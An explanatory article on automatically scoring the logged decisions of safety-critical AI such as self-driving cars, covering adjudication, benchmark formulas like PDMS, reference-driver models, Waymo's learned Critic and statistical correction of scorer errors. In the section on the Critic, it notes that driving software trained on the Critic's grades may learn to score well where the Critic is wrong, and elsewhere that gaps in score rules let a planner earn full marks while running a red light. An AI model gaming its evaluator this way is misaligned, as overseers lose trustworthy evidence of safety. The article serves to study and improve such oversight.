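# Automatic scoring and continuous evaluation of safety-critical AI decisions

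## What automatic scoring is and why it is proposed

In automatic scoring of safety-critical AI, one program, the scorer, grades the decisions of another, such as a system that drives a car or sets the dose of a drug. While the graded system runs in ordinary use, a recorder stores what it observed and decided, and the scorer marks each decision right or wrong or gives it a number. Continuous evaluation means doing this for as long as the system stays in service, instead of testing it once before release. Proponents want to use the accumulated marks as evidence that the system is safe enough now and stays safe enough after its makers change it.

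Automatic scoring belongs to a wider discipline called assurance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system used within its scope will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life. A test before release cannot easily provide such grounds for the later part of a system's life, and scoring is one proposal for providing them.

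### One braking decision, from log to approval

A self-driving car must decide many times a second whether to brake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a design in which one component, typically built with machine learning, proposes what the car should do next. A separate monitor checks each proposal and either allows it or intervenes, for example by handing control to a fallback that brakes. Each run of the monitor counts as one decision, however many camera images and radar readings went into it.

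The decision log holds the inputs for each run, the monitor's answer, the software version, and tags for conditions such as weather, light and type of road. Without the version number, nobody can tell which program a grade applies to. The tags show whether a good record came from the full range of conditions for which an authority approved the car (its operational design domain) or only from the easy ones. Salako and Muhammad concede that logging in this detail isn't always practicable, but they point to a large US field trial of connected vehicles that recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronized video.

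Next comes adjudication, which means working out what the right decision was. In this example intervening was right if the proposed action would have broken a safety condition fixed in advance, and allowing was right otherwise. The scorer compares that answer with the monitor's. Salako and Muhammad illustrate the result with an invented log, from which these five entries come:

| Entry | Speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor | Right answer | Grade |
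|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | allow | allow | correct |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | intervene | intervene | correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | intervene | allow | needless intervention (false positive) |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | allow | allow | correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | allow | intervene | missed intervention (false negative) |

No simple limit on the time left before contact would reproduce these grades. Dividing distance by closing speed gives slightly more time in entry 419, where intervening was right, than in entry 420, where it was wrong. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about real traffic, but they illustrate why the log has to keep the monitor's whole input and not just a few main measurements.

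Automatic scoring then combines the grades for single decisions into totals. Salako and Muhammad suppose 50,000 decisions made under the same conditions by the same software version, with two needless interventions and two missed ones, so 99.992% are correct. Even at that accuracy, the monitor misses a needed intervention about every 40 minutes at an assumed rate of ten decisions a second, because the 50,000 decisions fill less than an hour and a half. Whether this is alarming depends on whether the monitor intervenes at its next decision, a tenth of a second later, which the total does not show.

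The operator compares the totals with a threshold set beforehand. In a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, such a threshold belongs to a particular claim. When the rate of missed interventions crosses the threshold, the operator acts, perhaps by keeping the cars off certain roads, restoring an earlier version of the software or repairing it. Repaired software differs from what the authority certified, so it also needs approval. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, uses the term "continuous recertification" for changing safety arguments and their evidence along with the deployed system.

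### The case for scoring

The most obvious reason for automatic scoring is the number of decisions. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of those 50,000 decisions would need more than 800 hours, close to five months of full-time work, to review less than ninety minutes of driving by one car. Salako and Muhammad list the infeasible amount of human judgment required as one reason real operational records often lack detail. A program must therefore do most of the grading, but this doesn't show that it grades correctly.

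Scoring decisions made on the road can also help fill gaps left by testing before approval. Kapusta and colleagues observe that testers often cannot cover all foreseeable uses and uncommon conditions. For example, a passenger jet is unlikely to land on a highway, but people expect an autonomous car to avoid hitting one that does. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say more generally that nobody can completely anticipate the environments in which such systems will operate. Logs from the road will contain situations that no test designer thought of, but few of the most dangerous ones, because those rarely happen. Scoring therefore can't replace testing, since a test track can stage dangerous situations on demand.

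Even a thorough test goes out of date. Kapusta and colleagues list shifts in the incoming data, worn sensors, failing actuators and material fatigue among the causes. DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives the example of a camera system that detects obstacles for an autonomous ship. Fog or glare may set in, the camera may slowly degrade, the ship may call at a new port full of unfamiliar objects, or the operators may start to rely on the system in ways its designers did not expect. All of this can happen without any change to the software. A monthly score might show a decline that an old certificate would not. DNV sells assurance services and so has a stake in the conclusion, but the Department of Defense authors reach much the same one, calling periodic or event-driven revalidation "essential".

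Another argument for automatic scoring is that developers retrain and patch AI systems often, and repeating a full certification each time is slow and expensive. DNV advertises savings from limiting new assurance work to the modules that a change affects. Zheng and colleagues say engineers could avoid re-verifying the whole system if they show that the new component satisfies the same contracts as the old one, which is hard to do for a neural network. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also rejects constantly rerunning every test, but it treats every change as a new claim that needs its own evidence. This includes changes meant as improvements, such as adding human review or restricting what a system may do. *R-BED* presents its protocol as a proposal and the benefit of its method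 for allocating monitoring as a hypothesis, so it has not yet demonstrated any savings. Of all the arguments for scoring, the one about updates has the strongest commercial appeal, but a log supports it least directly because the log comes from the version that the update replaces.

Finally, accidents are too rare to serve as the only signal. A reasonably safe fleet may go a long time without a serious crash, and a crash comes too late to serve as a warning. Late braking, needless braking and narrow margins are far more common, and a scorer can count them. Airlines adopted this reasoning decades ago. Using these counts to judge safety also requires assuming that they rise and fall with the risk of a crash, and that assumption has to be justified.

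### The precedent in aviation

Crash investigators have long relied on flight recorders. *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the US General Accounting Office, described how some US airlines had begun to analyse recordings of uneventful flights, hoping to correct problems before they led to accidents. This practice is called flight data monitoring or flight data analysis, among other names.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which the agency still lists as active guidance, describes how software on the ground scans recorded flight data for "events", moments when a measurement crosses a limit. One example is descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute during an approach. Limits have two or more levels of severity. The software also takes routine measurements on every flight, even when no limit is crossed, so that analysts can see what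 normal operation looks like.

People then check the events. For example, the software flags an aircraft that strays far from the radio beam marking the runway's centreline, but a reviewer can dismiss the event if the crew was deliberately sidestepping to a parallel runway. The FAA reports that totals have proved more useful than the details of single flights for finding the causes of systemic problems. If all types of aircraft descend too fast at one airport, the problem probably lies with that airport, but if only one type does, analysts look for another cause.

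The current Australian guidance, *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025) from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), adds alert levels, which mark the point where a trend becomes unacceptable and triggers corrective action. Australia requires operators of certain aircraft to have such a programme, while the American programme is voluntary.

Flight data monitoring is an established method with official rules and years of use, but it is less clear from these documents how much it has improved safety. In 2004 the FAA wrote that it had "significant potential" to reduce accident rates, citing foreign airlines' experience and its own studies, which was an expectation rather than a measured effect. A bigger gap in the analogy is that flight data monitoring grades flights, mostly flown by human crews in already certified aircraft, and its results go into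 training, procedures and maintenance. CASA lists seven objectives for a programme, and approving a modified aircraft isn't one of them. Aviation is therefore a precedent for logging, scoring, totalling and acting on the results, but not for re-approval based on the scores.

### Two confusions to avoid

Scoring after the fact differs from runtime monitoring, in which a device watches the system as it runs and can intervene. Zheng and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture. A capable learned controller operates the machine while a monitor checks whether safety conditions still hold. If they fail, control passes to a simpler controller that engineers have verified to be safe. The monitor can prevent a crash, but it has to work within a fraction of a second on the information available at that moment. Zheng and colleagues note that some safety properties depend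 on future behaviour or take too long to compute. A scorer can use the ten seconds of recording after a decision and hours of computing time, but it cannot prevent a crash. In the braking example, the monitor intervenes on the road and the scorer later grades the monitor.

The other, more important confusion is to treat grades from a log of version 5.2 as if they showed that version 5.3 will be safe. They describe version 5.2, and the safety of version 5.3 is still a prediction about software that has not yet driven. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) distinguishes static assurance before deployment, dynamic assurance during operation, and evolution-time assurance after a modification. Logged grades fit naturally into dynamic assurance, but many of the hopes for them concern modifications.

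Suppose version 5.3 brakes half a second earlier than version 5.2. In entry 422, version 5.2 let the car carry on, and the rest of the recording, including how other drivers reacted, followed from that choice. Version 5.3 would already have slowed the car, so the scene would have been different, and the log has no recording of it. An engineer can still feed the old inputs to version 5.3 and grade its answers, but those inputs come from situations that version 5.2 brought about. Most of the hard problems in using logs as safety evidence arise when engineers use one version's logs to judge another version that has not yet driven.

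### The objection from critical engineering

Some engineers doubt that a measured record, however long, is the right basis for confidence in a safety-critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who draw on their experience with systems such as aircraft flight control, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that such confidence generally rests on a strong understanding of how the system works and how it interacts with its surroundings. They argue that engineers currently lack this understanding of machine learning and are left with black-box methods, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), which "deliver very low confidence". They are criticizing the testing of AI models, not the scoring of driving logs, but the criticism also applies to scoring, since a scorer marks outputs without explaining them.

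A nuclear reactor illustrates the difference between a design argument and a statistical one. One can argue from design that a civil reactor will never explode like a bomb because its core contains too little fissile material. This is much stronger than arguing that the core contains enough but is very unlikely to melt into the critical shape, because it covers every circumstance and not only those someone has sampled or modelled. The advantage grows with the stakes, because extreme risks call for failure rates of around one in a billion per hour, which no individual's experience can confirm.

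Bloomfield and Rushby also say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to flaws in the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. An automatic scorer also applies requirements that people wrote, so if a requirement is mistaken, decisions that comply with it will score well.

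The reply to the main objection is that scores can test the assumptions behind a design argument. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method leaves room for this, since it combines a deductive argument with inductive support for its assumptions. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s might start to brake 0.3 seconds after detecting an obstacle and then slow at 7 m/s² (illustrative figures). It would cover 4.5 metres before braking and about 16 while braking, so it would stop within 21 metres. If it detects every stationary obstacle at 30 metres, it stops in time. The arithmetic needs no road testing, but the delay, deceleration and detection distance do, and engineers can use a log to check whether each holds in rain, on worn tyres or after an update. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* offers a commercial version, in which software generates monitoring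 components from a formalized safety argument so that engineers can check its assumptions in the field.

The reply works well for the brakes. It works less well for the detection distance, because when a neural network does the detecting, nobody can explain why it should succeed at 30 metres every time, so the record is the only evidence for that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby would compensate through the architecture, for instance by adding a guard, a separate checking component that engineers can be highly confident in. The guard also relies on assumptions, including some about its sensors, and engineers can still use a log to test those.

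## How a logged decision becomes a score

### What the log has to hold

In the braking example, the log has to hold the monitor's other inputs as well as speeds and distances. Salako and Muhammad list the car's own state and recent history, the tracks of the relevant objects, and the planned path or control setting that the monitor had to allow or stop. Without the plan in the log, nobody can tell later what the monitor allowed.

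All of these recordings need a common clock. In the invented log, entries are a tenth of a second apart, and the gap to the object shrinks by about 0.7 metres between one entry and the next. If the radar's timestamps run a tenth of a second late, the scorer will judge entry 420 by the distance for entry 419, where the correct decision is the opposite.

The tags for operating conditions determine which total a grade counts towards. Salako and Muhammad sort decisions into narrow groups, such as daytime driving on dry city streets at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 m/s, under software version 5.2. In entry 418 of their log, the monitor rightly intervened at 15.1 m/s. The extra 0.1 m/s puts this entry in a neighbouring group, although it comes from the same approach to the same object. Narrow groups keep easy conditions apart from hard ones, but they can split one event across several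 totals, and they leave less data in each.

The recorder has to keep running after the decision because the scorer needs data from the following seconds to establish what happened. Analysts can add some labels later, but only if the raw recordings are kept. In the US field trial of connected vehicles, analysts went back to the synchronized video to label the road geometry, lighting and weather.

### Working out the right answer

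In adjudication, the assessors apply the agreed safety condition without looking at the monitor's output. The difficulty of judging whether carrying on would have broken the condition depends on whether the decision changed what happened next.

In entry 422 the monitor let the car continue, and the recording shows the condition being broken, so the scorer can read the right answer from the log. Salako and Muhammad call this factual adjudication. Entries 417 and 421 have the same kind of label. Salako and Muhammad also cite Farid and colleagues, who evaluated a monitor of motion predictions by comparing other road users' predicted movements with their actual ones.

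The monitor intervened in entries 418 to 420. Suppose the car braked and nobody got hurt. We would expect that outcome whether or not braking was necessary, so the scorer has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, using only data from before it. This is called counterfactual adjudication. It is fairly easy in a simulator, where engineers can run the same scene with the monitor off and then on, but they can't rerun a scene from a public road.

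According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the robotaxi company Waymo simulated what its car would have done in cases where a test driver took over from the software. It also had to model the other road users, because they might have reacted differently to a car on a different path. Waymo argues that this is feasible because only a few seconds matter, so a few factors, such as response time and braking ability, cover the plausible reactions. For simplicity, the published results use models that produce a single reaction to each situation. If a simulated driver at 15 m/s reacts half a second later, the car travels another 7.5 metres first, which can easily turn a near miss into a crash.

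The two kinds of error in the braking log rest on evidence of different quality. A missed intervention often shows up in the recording itself, but labeling an intervention as needless always requires reconstructing what would have happened without it. Changing the simulation can therefore change the count of needless interventions even if the monitor stays the same.

Even factual labels need care, because a later intervention can also change the outcome used for scoring. The monitor allowed entry 417 and intervened a tenth of a second later. Strictly, the recording can show whether allowing entry 417 was safe only if the safety condition could be checked before that intervention took effect. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive, but their statistics don't account for uncertainty about the labels.

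### Scoring by fixed rules

The monitor can give only two answers, but a path planner can produce countless paths, many of them acceptable, so its scorer has to grade each path by its qualities.

*NAVSIM* (2024), a public benchmark for driving software, scores decisions with fixed rules. The planner under test receives up to 1.5 seconds of recorded camera and laser-scanner data from real city driving, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It then outputs a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator moves the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The test is open-loop, meaning the planner's decision does not change the input it receives next.

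The result is the PDM score, or PDMS. The name comes from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same function to choose between candidate paths. The formula is:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
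| DAC, drivable-area compliance | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if at any moment the car, holding its speed and heading, would collide within less than a set time, otherwise 1 |
| C, comfort | Compares acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, with set limits |
| EP, ego progress | Distance covered along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover, from 0 to 1 |

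If every term for a path is 1 except progress, which is 0.8, the score is (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 0.92. If the car gets too close to another vehicle at one moment, TTC drops to 0 and the score falls to (0 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 0.5. If the car hits a cyclist and is at fault, NC is 0, so the score is 0 regardless of the other terms. If it hits a static object instead and the other terms stay the same, the score halves from 0.92 to 0.46, only slightly below the 0.5 for getting too close to a vehicle.

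Anyone can check a grade from fixed rules by hand, but the rules cover only what someone wrote down. PDMS has no term for stop signs or traffic lights, so a planner could run a red light across an empty junction and get full marks.

A second version of the benchmark closes some of these gaps with an extended score, EPDMS. It adds traffic lights and direction of travel to the terms that multiply the whole score, and lane keeping and further comfort measures to the weighted average (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). It also gives the planner full marks on any term that the human driver in the recording failed (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). This is sensible when a parked lorry forced everyone over the line, or when the map is wrong, but it also means that a planner loses no marks for running a red light if the human ran it too.

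### Scoring against a reference

An evaluator can score a decision without writing rules by comparing it with someone else's. The simplest reference is what a person did in the same situation, such as the dose a clinician chose or the path a human driver took. The log often already contains that answer, so scoring takes almost no extra work.

*NAVSIM* criticizes benchmarks that measure the distance between a planned path and the recorded human one, because they penalize safe paths that differ from the human's. On nuScenes, an older dataset in which about 75% of scenes involve trivial straight driving, a program that knew only the car's own motion and nothing about the road achieved state-of-the-art results by this measure. On the harder scenes in *NAVSIM*, a similar program had a PDMS of 65.6 out of 100, while all the planners with sensors scored above 83.

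Scoring a drug-dosing program by its agreement with clinicians has the same problem. If most patients stay on yesterday's dose, a program that always repeats that dose will agree with the clinicians most of the time, but it will fail to adjust the dose for patients whose condition has changed. The score also counts the program's correct dose as an error when the clinician chose the wrong one.

A model of how a competent person would have acted avoids some of this, since it can be run in situations that no human driver has recorded. Waymo (2022) introduced one called NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict). In a later post, Waymo (2022) says that no one performs at this level, because everyone looks away sometimes. The company used NIEON, among other methods, before it removed the human driver in Phoenix and San Francisco, and has since used the model to evaluate new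 software releases.

To simulate such a driver, we need to know when the reaction time starts. In a laboratory, it starts when a light comes on. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that traffic often has no such obvious starting point, for example when a car drifts gradually out of its lane. Waymo's researchers start the clock when the evidence begins to contradict what a driver would expect. The response time then depends on how long the surprising event takes to build up, so the response to a sudden event is faster.

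*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo sets the strictness of the test by choosing the reference driver's response time. Waymo uses a larger constant in the response-time formula for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. A larger constant makes the reference driver slower and therefore easier to beat, so the test is stricter when a vulnerable road user is at risk. The choice is defensible, but nobody could derive it from data on reaction times.

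*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied the NIEON reference driver to reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. The software did better in every conflict. These results are impressive, since NIEON is a stricter benchmark than any real driver, but the sample is small and Waymo's researchers were testing their company's software against its own model.

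Waymo (2026) has since presented a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models whether they would brake, swerve or do both, and how they would correct themselves as the situation develops. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) built the underlying model at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, and their research is public in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.

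The simulated driver follows a plan and repeatedly predicts how the next few seconds might go, assuming at first that other people will follow the rules of the road. It compares these possible futures with a driver's preferences, such as keeping up speed, staying in lane and, above all, not crashing. The worse the current plan looks, the faster a quantity called surprise accumulates. When surprise reaches a threshold, the model searches for a better plan.

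In one run, two cars travel at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver needs 0.6 seconds to perceive this, because people judge distance by how fast an object grows in their field of view and can't detect slow growth. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold. Moving the foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

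Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that enters the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, a car turning right into the driver's path. Its median reaction times there were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. The model handles only one other vehicle, which doesn't react, and it ignores glare, fog and darkness.

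When an oncoming car headed straight for it at a shallow angle, ReD collided in 82.3% of runs, and most of the human participants collided too. The rate fell to 51.6% when the model could consider ten times as many plans. These collisions are a success for a model of human behaviour, but they are a problem for a benchmark, because a car could crash in this situation most of the time and still match the reference. Waymo calls ReD a "careful, competent human driver benchmark", but the experiments compare it with ordinary simulator participants, and they don't establish whether those participants' performance is good enough for a robotaxi.

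### Learned critics

Some faults, such as an awkward turn or a misreading of a police officer's gestures, are hard to write rules for or to catch by comparison with a reference driver. Developers can train a model, called a learned critic, to recognize poor decisions. Waymo has described its version, the Critic, in two company posts.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the company adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to drive, to simulate traffic and, as the Critic, to evaluate driving. These "teacher" models are too big to process hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. The teacher Critic produces training signals and test sets, while the student Critic goes through driving logs, picks out problematic scenes and grades the driving.

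When the Critic flags a scene from the road, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the driving software on them. It then tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. The new version also needs approval under Waymo's safety framework before release. In a second loop, the driving software trains in simulation, where the Critic helps assign rewards or penalties.

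According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Waymo tunes it to catch anything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Engineers concentrate on the most complex cases, and Waymo also uses expert judgment and other evaluation methods to make deployment decisions.

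According to the post, the driving software risks "grading its own homework" without a good Critic. The same worry applies to the Critic, because by the company's own description both derive from the same foundation model, so a rare object that this model represents badly could escape them both. The driving software also learns partly from the Critic's feedback, so it may learn to score well where the Critic is wrong. Waymo has a separate layer of software in the car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer may well catch some of what the Critic misses, but it doesn't check the Critic's grades.

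Neither post reports how often the Critic misses a dangerous decision or flags a harmless one, how often human reviewers overrule it, or how it weighs a risky gap against a rough stop. A spokesperson said the company wanted to give AI specialists a detailed look at its technology (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*). The posts are informative for that purpose, but anyone deciding whether the Critic's grades can count as safety evidence mainly needs the error rates.

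### Value judgements in the score

The weights in a formula like PDMS are judgments about what matters. Progress and time to collision both have a weight of 5. With every other term at 1, a car that gets nowhere for four seconds on an open road scores (5 + 2 + 0) / 12, or 0.58, the same as a car that makes full progress but comes dangerously close to another vehicle.

*NAVSIM* took these weights from the rule-based planner and a 2023 planning competition, and defends them by noting that the top three entries in its own competition would have kept their ranks under equal weights. That is a good defence of a ranking but a weaker one of a pass mark, because equal weights would raise the score of the earlier close-approach example from 0.5 to 0.6, enough to pass a threshold of 0.55.

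Scoring methods also differ in which harms reduce a score to zero. Under PDMS, an at-fault bump at walking pace, a fatal collision with a pedestrian and a brief excursion off the drivable area all score 0. Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which planners drive whole routes in a simulator, instead multiplies the score for a route by a penalty factor. Wang and colleagues report factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a planner that hits a pedestrian and then completes the route keeps half its score.

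Excess caution is harder to score. One version of Bench2Drive's rules also applies the factor of 0.7 to driving too slowly, the same penalty as for running a red light. Another version reports speed separately and allows more time. A planner called Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the first version and 73.86 under the second. There is good reason to penalize timid driving, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash behind it. PDMS barely reflects this danger, because *NAVSIM* doesn't count being hit from behind as the car's fault.

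Finally, a scorer can grade the decision or its outcome. *NAVSIM* replays what other people did, so a planner that speeds past a parked van gets full marks if no child ran out from behind it. When Schumann and colleagues removed the uncertainty from their simulated driver's predictions, it avoided every collision with the oncoming car by swerving early. A scorer that grades only outcomes would reward this strategy, but they warn that it was better only in hindsight. If the other driver had steered back into lane, the early swerve could have caused the crash.

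Grading the decision means judging it by what a driver could reasonably have expected at the time. This is fairer, and it is the purpose of a reference driver, but it requires agreement on what counts as reasonable. Salako and Muhammad's rule marks the intervention in entry 420 as an error because carrying on would have been safe, though a driving instructor might well have approved of the intervention.

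### What an average hides

*NAVSIM* calculates PDMS for each scene and then averages over scenes. An at-fault collision reduces a scene's score to zero, but higher scores in other scenes can offset that zero in the average. Suppose a planner scores 0.92 in every scene because its progress is 0.8. If a new version raises progress to 0.81, it can have 45 more at-fault collisions in every 10,000 scenes and keep the same average.

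Something similar happens with real planners. The table shows their results on *NAVSIM*'s test set, in percent. It leaves out comfort, which is nearly perfect for all of them. The figures for SafeDrive and DriveSuprim come from Wang and colleagues, and those for one version of DrivoR come from *Driving on Registers* (2026).

| Driver | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 |
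| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DrivoR | 99.1 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

DriveSuprim scores worse than SafeDrive on all three safety terms but has the higher total because it makes more progress. It falls 1.4 points short of a perfect collision score, while SafeDrive falls 0.5 points short. In a test set of about 12,000 scenes, that corresponds to a zero for collisions in roughly 170 scenes for DriveSuprim and 60 for SafeDrive. Anyone choosing by total score would therefore pick the planner with nearly three times the collision shortfall. Some of these collisions would not happen on a real road, where other drivers would brake. Whether PDMS predicts driving in traffic that reacts is a separate question.

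DrivoR's total score almost equals the human's, but its collision score is 0.9 points lower, a difference of about 110 scenes. The comparison is a little unfair to DrivoR because the human's perfect safety scores result from how the scenes were selected. The benchmark excludes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8. Colliding, driving off the road or keeping a dangerously small gap each lowers the score to 0.58 or less, so this filter removes every scene in which the human did any of these.

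The score depends just as much on the mix of scenes. *NAVSIM* reports that a program that holds its speed and heading regardless of what is ahead scored 79% on the unfiltered recordings, 12 points below human drivers at 91%. After a filter removed the easy scenes, the program scored 22% and the humans 95%. Logs from ordinary service resemble the unfiltered recordings because most driving is uneventful, so scores from those logs also understate how much worse such a program drives than a human.

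*S2Planner* (2026) warns against recalculating PDMS from columns of averages like those in the table. The result can differ from the average of the scene scores. For example, one scene might have an at-fault collision and another might have the car leaving the road, with every other term at 1. Each scene scores 0, so the true average is 0. But the average NC and average DAC are both 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25.

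*NAVSIM* suggests that future versions may need to assess several objectives separately. Safety evidence needs at least a separate count of severe errors, broken down by type and operating condition. The braking log needs the same breakdown, because its 99.992% score would be the same if all four errors had been missed interventions.

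## Errors of the scorer

A separate count of severe errors is useful only if the scorer finds them. Every scorer misses some hazardous decisions and flags some harmless ones, so anyone using its grades as evidence has to know how often it makes each kind of error.

### False alarms when hazards are rare

Suppose a fleet logs 1,000,000 decisions, of which 10 are hazardous. The scorer catches 90% of the hazardous decisions (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred marks a real hazard.

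This scorer is right about 99.9% of decisions, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of them, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a scorer when hazards are rare. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that grade other models' answers. If most answers are correct, a grader that accepts nearly all of them has high accuracy even if it can barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

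The false alarms are a nuisance but manageable. At one minute per flag, a reviewer gets through all 1,009 in about 17 hours and confirms 9 hazards. However, the raw number of flags is a poor measure of safety if an operator skips the review. If an update doubles the hazards from 10 to 20, the expected number of flags rises from 1,009 to 1,018. The operator would probably not notice, because chance alone moves the count by about 30 from one batch of a million decisions to the next.

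### What an audit can rule out

Missed hazards are harder to find, because auditors have to look for them among nearly a million unflagged decisions. Suppose they check 3,000 of these at random and find no hazards. If 0.1% of the unflagged decisions were hazardous, a sample of this size would still contain no hazards about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore rules out only hazard rates above about 0.1% among the unflagged decisions, so up to about 1,000 hazards could still have been missed.

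In this example the scorer missed one hazard, but the auditors don't know that. They have confirmed 9 hazards and know only that the scorer missed between 0 and 1,000 others, so it could be catching anywhere from 1% to 100% of hazards. To rule out even 10 missed hazards, they would have to review about 260,000 unflagged decisions without finding a hazard. At one minute each, that is more than two years of full-time work.

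Engineers can estimate sensitivity with less work by giving the scorer known hazards from a test track, a simulator or past incidents. If it catches 90 out of 100, its sensitivity for hazards of that sort is probably between 83% and 94%. To apply this figure to the road, engineers have to assume that the known hazards are representative of the ones that occur there. This is a strong assumption because they probably had the known hazards in mind when they built the scorer.

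Auditors can also sample more heavily where they expect misses, for example among decisions the scorer nearly flagged. This works as long as they know each decision's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

### Correcting a score with human labels

When the errors in question are more common, a modest number of human labels can correct the scorer's total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for language models that grade answers, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to hazards, it starts from the fact that some flags are true alarms and the rest are false ones:

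f = s × h + a × (1 − h)

Here f is the share of decisions the scorer flags, h is the true share of hazardous decisions, s is the sensitivity and a is the false-alarm rate. Solving for h gives:

h = (f − a) / (s − a)

Suppose the scorer looks for needlessly hard braking and flags 6.4% of decisions, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The true share is then (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 5%. If the engineers had put the false-alarm rate at 1.8%, a tenth too low, they would have got 5.2%, which is close enough for most purposes.

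The same mistake badly distorts estimates of rare hazards. In the fleet example, using the true false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives the correct answer of 10 hazards in a million. An estimated rate of 0.09% gives 121, and one of 0.11% gives a negative number. Measuring the rate to within about a tenth of its value would take labels for roughly 100,000 harmless decisions.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't require separate estimates of the two error rates. People label a random sample of the log, and the analyst calculates:

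estimate = average score over the whole log + average of (human label − score) over the sample

For example, the scorer flags 4% of all decisions for hard braking. In a random sample of 2,000, it flags 90 (4.5%), while the reviewers find fault with 110 (5.5%). The scorer's figure is one percentage point too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole log is 5%. The human labels alone would have given 5.5%, because the sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged decisions than the log.

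This estimate is unbiased even if the scorer is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. But if the scorer is bad enough, the estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the scores by how well they predict the labels.

The sample that reviewers check has to be random and include unflagged decisions. If reviewers see only flagged decisions, they can overturn flags but can't find hazards the scorer missed, so their corrections can only make the system look safer. If they pick cases that look interesting, the scorer errors they measure may differ a lot from its errors on the rest.

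Old labels are also risky. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the proportion of bad decisions differs between the labelled set and the log. The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid despite such a difference, provided the scorer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both.

The scorer's error rates may change when the graded system changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model grade two others on biology questions. The difference s − a, the denominator of the formula, was 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. Fiedler found that applying the error rates measured on one model to both can confidently rank the worse model higher. An operator who measures the scorer's error rates on version 5.2 and reuses them for version 5.3 runs the same risk.

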